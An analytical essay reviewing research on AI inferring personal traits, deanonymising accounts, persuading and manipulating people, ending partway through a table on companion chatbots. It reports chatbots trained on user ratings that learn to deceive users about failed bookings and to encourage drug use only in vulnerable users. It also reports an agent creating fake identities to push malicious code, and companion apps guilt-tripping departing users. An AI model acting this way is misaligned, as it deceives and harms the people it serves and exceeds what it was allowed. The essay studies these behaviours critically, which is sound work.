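The writer gives no job title, age or town, but "ward" and "night shift" point to hospital work, most likely nursing. Someone who has done it for fifteen years is at least in their thirties, and the child is young enough to need taking to school, so the writer is probably between 35 and 50. The remark about the back is health information. The writer probably lives in Nottingham, because "school run" is a British expression, "cob" is what people in the East Midlands and some neighbouring areas call a bread roll, and Nottingham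 is the only city in the East Midlands with trams.

A model would probably also infer that the writer is a woman, since most nurses are women and "Dad" sounds like the child's father. That guess is much weaker, because "Dad" may be the writer's own father helping out, and the writer may be a male porter.

An attentive reader from the region could do the same, but few would do it for a million posts. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested how well language models do this in their 2023 paper *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as age, sex, income, occupation and location. GPT-4, the best model at the time, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that models could do this 240 times as fast as human readers and at a hundredth of the cost.

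However, human readers, not the users themselves, supplied the answers counted as correct, as they do for many emotion labels. A whole profile is also less likely to be entirely right than any one trait in it. If a model gets each of four traits right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 52% of the time.

More recent work suggests that even this much computing power may be unnecessary. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) concludes that relatively simple machine-learning models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. Such models learn which words and phrases are more common in one group than in another, rather than deducing traits from details like the tram, so they can use signals that the writer never notices giving. Our night worker could leave out the tram, but would find it far harder to change lifelong habits of phrasing. The paper also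 suggests that large language models may detect such signals even better, a conjecture that the 2023 results make plausible.

### From a profile to a name

Each trait a post reveals reduces the number of people who could have written it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 people in Nottingham work nights on hospital wards, that a third of them have a child at primary school, and that a fifth of those have fifteen years' service. A post revealing all this could have come from 200 people. If its writer later mentions singing a solo in a particular choir, that might leave only one of them, even though neither post identifies anybody by itself.

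Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. A language model goes through an anonymous account's posts and lists details that could identify the writer. The system then searches a large collection of profiles for similar ones, and a model checks whether any of the closest candidates is the same person. The researchers tested the system by linking accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles, and by matching separate sets of Reddit posts by the same user. When it was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

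The researchers checked the Hacker News matches using people whose profiles linked the two accounts. People who openly identify themselves probably write less guardedly than a whistleblower does, so the 68% may overstate the risk to someone trying to hide. The figure is a better guide to the risk for the many people who use a pseudonym and assume that nobody will look. Such a tool would be useful to police and governments, and software that rewrites posts to remove identifying details offers only partial protection.

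### Secrets, long observation and costly mistakes

Chatbots can ask people for private information as well as infer it from what they post. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen (2025) described social deduction games that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran with 16,000 participants. The participants had an incentive to withhold information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen called the systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but gave no success rates. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on two years of studies with over 80,000 participants, also lists inference among the abilities that the institute has demonstrated in AI models.

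The games are useful because players try to hide information from a machine, which the people in Social-IQ videos don't do. But a player who gives away a secret loses only a game. An employee who hasn't yet told her manager she is pregnant may guard that fact much more carefully, and she may also face a chatbot that talks to her every day.

Most of these tests cover only short interactions. Social-IQ clips last a minute and DialToM excerpts run to about 200 words, whereas an employer or a companion chatbot can observe someone for years. Over that time, a system could compare the man's "fine" with a hundred earlier ones and learn whether it usually means anything. It would also have to notice when an old conclusion was no longer true. Zhou and colleagues leave a dedicated long-term memory to future work and note that their method doesn't guarantee faithful recall over long periods.

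Benchmarks also count every wrong answer the same, however much it could harm the person concerned. Suppose the system of Lermen and colleagues performed at its best on 1,000 anonymous accounts, each with a true match among the candidates. It would name 680 writers correctly and about 75 people wrongly. An advertiser could ignore those errors, but a company looking for the source of a leak might fire some of the people wrongly named, who would find it very hard to prove that they did not write the posts.

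## Whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive

Suppose a company wants the man in the office video to drop his complaint. An AI system with evidence that he cared more about his reputation than about money could offer to correct the record without mentioning his pay. Many people who warn about manipulation assume that a system could keep adapting to a person in this way. The system would infer a profile of the person, choose the message it predicts will work best on someone with that profile, and use each reply to revise the profile and choose the next message.

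The choice of message is a maximisation:

m* = the message m that maximises E[Δ | m, p]

Here m is any message the system could send, p is the profile inferred so far, and Δ is how far the person moves in the direction the operator wants. E is the expected value, an average over the unknowns. The system sends m*, updates p with what the reply reveals, and solves the problem again. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that works in much this way. At each turn, the agent infers the other person's intention, desire and belief from the conversation so far, and uses these to predict the best strategy for its next message.

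A good argument that would sway anybody also scores well in this formula. The contribution of the profile is only the difference between two averages:

gain = average effect of the best message for each person − average effect of the best single message for everyone

In an invented audience, half the people care most about cost and half about fairness. An argument about cost moves the first half by 8 points and the second by 6, while an argument about fairness moves them by 3 and 7. Sending everyone the cost argument produces an average shift of 7 points. Perfect tailoring produces 7.5, so profiling people adds half a point. If the system sorts people correctly only 80% of the time and tailors every message to that sorting, the average drops to 6.9, slightly worse than not tailoring at all. A system that accounted for its errors would send everyone the cost argument, so profiling would add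 nothing.

Personalisation therefore makes an AI more persuasive only if people differ in which message works best on them and the system can tell them apart. Experiments have to establish both conditions, since neither is obvious.

### Tests of tailored messages

Sandra Matz and colleagues made the best-known early case for tailoring in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). They had ChatGPT write short messages to suit a reader's personality, political outlook or moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the tailored messages influenced readers more than untailored ones. Much of the evidence was readers' own ratings of how persuasive they found a message, and such ratings are easier to shift than beliefs.

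In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues studied debates rather than single messages. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds than human opponents of bringing participants closer to its side. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of doing so, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%.

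The figure comes from a comparison with human debaters, so it combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Later work sometimes claims more than the figure supports. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

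A much larger study by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), led by Kobi Hackenburg, found that adapting answers to people's attitudes and demographics moved attitudes by less than one extra point on average, on a 100-point scale. The institute tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, in three experiments with over 76,000 participants. Simon (2026) summarises the main results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The models moved attitudes by around 10 points compared with a control group. Models persuaded better when they packed more facts into their answers or had extra training in persuasion.

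Argyle (2025) reached a similar conclusion using persuasive messages from GPT-4, about immigration in one study and school policy in another. Messages customised to the reader changed minds, but hardly more than a single generic message did.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments used different kinds of information to personalise persuasion. Matz and colleagues matched messages to traits such as extraversion or moral values, which plausibly affect what kind of appeal a person likes. Salvi's team gave the model mostly demographic facts, such as age and education. These are poor predictors of which argument for a new railway line will convince someone, and a model that relies on them may just be using a stereotype.

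The form of the exchange also matters. The writer of a single message has to guess the reader's objections, whereas a chatbot can respond to them as they come up. Even without a profile, it already adapts to the person to some extent. The finding that personalisation adds little therefore shows only that stored facts about people add little to a chatbot that is already responding to them.

Responding to what a person says could make an AI more persuasive. Simon reports that conversations in the UK study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages, depending on the model. But conversations also contain more material and hold attention longer, so adapting to the person may explain only part of the difference. Argyle found that interaction added little effect.

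The answer can also depend on the baseline, because only a comparison between the same AI with and without the profile isolates the gain defined above. In an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, voters wrote down the reasons for their preferences, the researchers gave these to a chatbot, and each voter then talked for about six minutes with a version that favoured Trump or Harris, according to Smithsonian magazine. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. These are large effects for a short conversation, but they don't show how much the written reasons contributed. The researchers did test the role of information, and PsyPost reports that preventing the chatbot from using facts and evidence cut its effect by more than half.

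Direct tests were also very rare until recently. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation, and most had people rate a single static message.

### Persuaders that model the other side

Critics could object that demographics, which these tests rely on, are a poor substitute for social reasoning. A fairer test would use a system that works out what the other side believes and adapts to it. *ToMAP* (2025) describes such a persuader, trained with theory of mind. In the training conversations, a model called Alice tries to get Bob, another AI, to fully support a claim. Bob is instructed to be sensible and weigh the quality of Alice's arguments. Success against Bob is weak evidence about people, who get tired, take offence and may agree just to end the conversation.

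In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 participants wearing virtual-reality headsets argued aloud with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics such as AI ethics and the cost of living. The headset could send the chatbot the participant's heart rate and pupil size, which the experimenter revealed only before the third of four conversations. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had felt persuaded and whether they thought the chatbot was using non-verbal information. Even when each participant serves as their own comparison, a sample of 24 can reliably detect only fairly large effects. The study shows that people can build a chatbot that reads bodily signals and responds to them during an argument, but it leaves open whether this changes minds.

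### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study comparing AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

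The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held roughly 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

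| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters afterwards made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

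The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

### Information or insight into people?

These results suggest that the AI won by supplying more information. The researchers had prompted it to persuade in that way. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people.

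The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and of how well it understood them by about 7. Reading people did not obviously help the human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

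The AI's lead was also statistically significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. If one fact-heavy approach works on nearly everyone, giving the AI a profile of each person would not make it much more persuasive.

But the limits changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, tests the components of such conversations separately. It tests whether informative counterarguments are enough without overt persuasion, and in one condition participants get a single tailored message instead of a dialogue. Volume may be only part of the explanation, for instance on questions that a few good facts can settle.

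Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little, or people could take a long list as a sign of a strong case. More claims also raise the chance that a person meets the one argument they are receptive to. If that is the reason, volume is a substitute for personalisation, because a system that can make 37 claims barely needs to guess which will work on a particular listener, as a debater limited to five would have to.

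Claims don't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants were almost no more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deception directly by having models argue with 3,996 Americans for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. An operator who wants to mislead the public may therefore gain more from a model that invents evidence than from personal data on each citizen.

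People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. This effect does not require the system to know anything about the individual it is persuading.

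An AI's persuasiveness depends partly on people seeing it as neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and those who read it pushed back more.

### From opinions to money, and how long it lasts

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7. Participants rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive mechanisms they were asked about, so the ratings don't identify one cause. They may have rated it higher because it had convinced them.

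When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, most of the effect on opinions had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

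### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that was closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 participants randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that, without revealing its purpose, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and afterwards had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

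The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. The open conversation supports this reading because it shows that AI could change these participants' views on this policy. Stubborn participants or an unusually settled issue therefore can't explain the weak stealth result.

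The result does depend on how often people encountered the hidden argument. Someone who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might have seen it once in eight weeks, or never. The average therefore measures the chatbot's influence under natural use, which is what matters for elections, but not how strongly a hidden argument affects someone who reads it. A chatbot would have more chances to influence people on topics they raise more often, such as immigration during a campaign or their own marriage.

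The choice of model may matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A more capable chatbot might also be better at steering a conversation toward a chosen subject.

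The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The true stealth effect could be zero or a few times the reported figure, but either way it would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

In an older laboratory study, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 299 people worked with a language model on political opinions and on dividing up a budget. They didn't know that some versions of the model had a liberal or conservative slant. The slant could influence their decisions, but the tasks guaranteed that politics came up.

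The stealth chatbot adapted to people in at least one way, by arguing against what each of them already believed. This did not make up for the lack of a captive audience. Kalla did not compare it with a version that knew more or less about its users, so the experiment can't measure how much a profile adds to persuasion.

### Why the effects are hard to see in the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for the effects that should be visible by now if AI persuades better than champion debaters, and finds almost none. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. A few campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted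 replied, and that only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention, tend not to hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Getting that attention can be difficult. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

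The midterms provide better evidence of how many voters AI reached than of how well it persuaded them. AI-generated advertisements can't answer a voter's objections, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The text-message figures imply that between 2 and 3 in every 1,000 targeted voters had a long exchange with the chatbot. Even if each of them moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average for the whole target group would move by at most about 0.03 points, which is too little for any poll to detect. The conversations might therefore have been as persuasive as they are in a laboratory without visibly affecting the results.

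Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, none of which had gained traction with a real audience, and many of which wrote replies to their own posts. The report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and it could cover only operations that OpenAI had caught, while successful ones would be harder to find. Still, the fact that large effects could go unseen is not enough evidence that they exist.

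Simon expects attention to remain the bottleneck, and cites an estimate that persuading a voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is significant but limited, because a campaign that automates the debate still has to get people to listen.

The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasiveness of any one message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company behind such a chatbot doesn't have to seek people out. Kalla's experiment resembles this situation more than a campaign text does, and its effect was tiny. But if the one-point shift is real, a dominant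 chatbot that pushed all its users the same way could decide a close election.

People may also be harder to persuade about politics than about other subjects, because voters hear from both sides and many settled their views long ago. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots influenced what people bought. A shopper who asks a chatbot which headphones to buy is already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Their own study paired strangers, and they warn that its results may not extend to persuaders whom people know and trust. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year is no longer a stranger, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether knowing that person would make it more persuasive.

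## Manipulative tactics and emotional pressure

The persuasion experiments mostly measured how much people changed their views, and the AI's lead over human debaters seems to have come from supplying more information, which isn't manipulation in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influence works. A rational persuader is open about the goal and relies on facts, reasons and evidence, so the attempt succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately avoids that scrutiny by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

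A chatbot trying to get the man in the office video to drop his complaint could tell him that most complaints like his fail and show him the records to read before he decides. If it invents a five o'clock deadline for a settlement offer, the tactic works only as long as he doesn't check. A true statement can also be manipulative. Reminding him of his mortgage every time he hesitates tells him nothing new but may frighten him into signing. Coercion differs from these tactics because it takes options away from him.

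Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. The attempt to manipulate is itself a process harm because it doesn't respect a person's right to think a decision through. An outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. The man suffers only the process harm if he ignores the false deadline, but he suffers both if he signs and gives up money he was owed. If his complaint was hopeless, the lie may have left him better off, but it was still a process harm.

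Developers can count the manipulative tactics in a model's messages before they release the model. Measuring the outcomes of those tactics is harder because it requires human subjects, and researchers can't ethically inflict serious losses on them.

### Gemini 3 Pro in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured both processes and outcomes for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, gave their view again and then had a chance to act on it.

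In the policy studies, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

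The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the first, participants chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as steering them towards the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, Gemini had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. People in the control condition used no AI and instead turned over cards that favoured one side.

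A separate AI model then searched all the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The study found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt.

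The 8.8% is the more worrying figure because nobody had asked for those tactics. It also understates how many people encountered one. If the cues were spread at random over conversations with five responses each, about 37% of the conversations would contain at least one. The cues probably clustered in some conversations, which would make the share lower than 37%.

The covert goal appears to cause most of this behaviour. In additional conversations with simulated users, the rate was 22.3% with a covert goal and 1.9% when Gemini only had to help the user reach a decision.

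All these rates are approximate. The AI judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. The difference between the conditions is more reliable than either condition's rate alone, because the same judge scored both.

### Why more cues did not mean more success

The instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but often barely changed the results. The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts. People who started neutral or on the favoured side "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale. People who started on the other side "flipped" if they crossed the middle.

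| Outcome | Covert goal plus tactics | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemini on 12 outcomes, these six plus two actions for each subject. Only three differences were statistically significant: strengthened views in finance and both changes of view in health. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly, and policy was the only subject in which the researchers had counted cues. In finance, 62% of participants staked some of their bonus after talking to the version with tactics, 60% after talking to the version without them and 52% after reading the cards.

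One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on outside sources were associated with more change. The effects of a mixture of tactics could therefore cancel out. But these are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The arguments may also have caused most of the change in both versions, leaving little for the tactics to add.

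Health was the exception, perhaps because the version without tactics was so poor there. Participants found it repetitive and rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5. They rated the version with tactics as more helpful and more knowledgeable, so it may have done better because it held a better conversation.

The cards were also one-sided, but they were short and static, so any difference between Gemini and the cards combines the effects of conversation, extra information and manipulation. No participants talked to a neutral AI, or to one that argued openly and honestly for the same side. The results show that Gemini with a covert goal changed more minds than the cards did on finance and policy, but not how much of that was due to manipulation. The researchers themselves call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

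The cards also distort comparisons between subjects. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In finance, the odds that people strengthened their view were 4.76 times as high with the tactics version as with the cards, but in health they were only 1.04 times as high. Yet the share of people who strengthened their view after talking to the tactics version was lowest in finance, at 49%, and highest in health, at 59%. The ratios differ so much because the finance cards convinced hardly anyone, while the health cards, which posed as reviews from a focus group, were very persuasive.

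The participants' country made a clearer difference. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which a test on Americans alone would have missed. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their views.

Many participants also seem to have misjudged the chatbot's purpose. In finance, they gave both versions an average of 3.8 out of 5 for the statement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves.

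### A hidden goal compared with a neutral assistant

An earlier and much smaller experiment did include a neutral AI. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each discussed decisions with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative one had a hidden goal and a points system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third assistant had the same goal and points, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

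Each participant worked through three financial or three emotional situations, rating four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. In one financial situation, participants chose a fitness tracker. One harmful option looked like a scam, another exceeded the budget, and a third had a low price but an expensive subscription. The emotional situations concerned self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. The best option in these was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

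In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 60% with the one with the list of strategies, and 28% with the neutral assistant (36% according to the paper's abstract). In the emotional situations, they did so in 42% of cases with each of the first two assistants and 13% with the neutral one. People switched to the best financial option in 32% of cases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5% with the other two.

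Because all three groups talked to an AI, conversation alone can't explain these gaps, which are large even if the abstract's figure is the right one. However, participants were role-playing invented situations, with nothing of their own to lose and no brand names to guide them. Each combination of assistant and decision type also had only about 39 participants. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden goal can make an AI's advice work against the person receiving it, but not that 60% of real shoppers would fall for a scam.

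Sabour and colleagues' comparison shows that a would-be manipulator gains little by giving the model a list of strategies. Their conclusion that a hidden goal alone is enough to cause harm goes too far, because they also told the manipulative assistant without the list to reason about the user's beliefs, intentions and emotions, to consider weaknesses linked to the user's personality, and to select a strategy. GPT-4o probably already knew plenty of strategies from its training.

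Most participants called even the manipulative assistants helpful. In comments on the financial conversations, 13% of those who had talked to the manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of those who had talked to the one with the list. The figures for the emotional conversations were 8% and 10%. People may have been less suspicious in the emotional conversations because they know that advisers earn money from purchases but don't expect anyone to profit from bad advice about a friend.

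### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In both studies the researchers gave the model its hidden goal. Training that rewards a chatbot for its users' approval can produce similar behaviour even when nobody gives it such a goal. Companies are interested in this kind of training because users rate replies for free with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

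The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and used other AI models to play the users. The chatbot talked with many of these users, who rated the conversations. Training then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. When users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the chatbot learned to provide it. When its booking tool failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error. In political conversations it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

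Users are unlikely to all reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mixed population in the therapy conversations. Even when only 2% of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while everyone else received proper advice.

Hypothetical ratings show why such a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 0.8 on average and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% rate them 0.3 and 0.9.

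| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

The targeted strategy scores only slightly higher overall, but it loses nothing with other users, so training still favours it. Because it targets so few users, the behaviour is also hard to find. A tester who poses as an ordinary user sees only good advice, and the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

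Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though they improved scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

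These results come from simulated users and from models that are now old and small, although Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 27 billion parameters. The results show that this kind of training can produce manipulative models, but they do not measure how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. A study with human raters, cited by Williams and colleagues, offers some support at lower stakes. In it, Wen and colleagues found that training on people's ratings can teach a model to convince those people that wrong answers are right.

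DeepMind's definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, so it is hard to apply to such cases. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the chatbot almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can't establish whether the manipulation was deliberate. Encouraging a user to take drugs is dangerous whether or not it is deliberate, which is a good reason to judge a message by how it influences people.

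AI agents can also pressure people when given a difficult task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute had disabled some safeguards but had not told the agent to deceive anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

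### Companion chatbots and the goodbye

A company can also have a commercial reason to pressure its users emotionally. Companion chatbots, which offer an ongoing friendship or romance, earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so longer conversations tend to bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

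Across three sets of real conversations with chatbots, between 11% and 23% included a user saying goodbye, and the share was higher in longer conversations. To see how apps respond, the researchers held 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a standard farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

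One study found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

The average depends on what counts as manipulation. About a third of the manipulative replies, the largest category, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say out of politeness. Without these replies, the average would still be at least 25%. Other replies are harder to excuse, such as those where the chatbot claimed to need the user or described grabbing the user's arm.

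De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges instead of chatting and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

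| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
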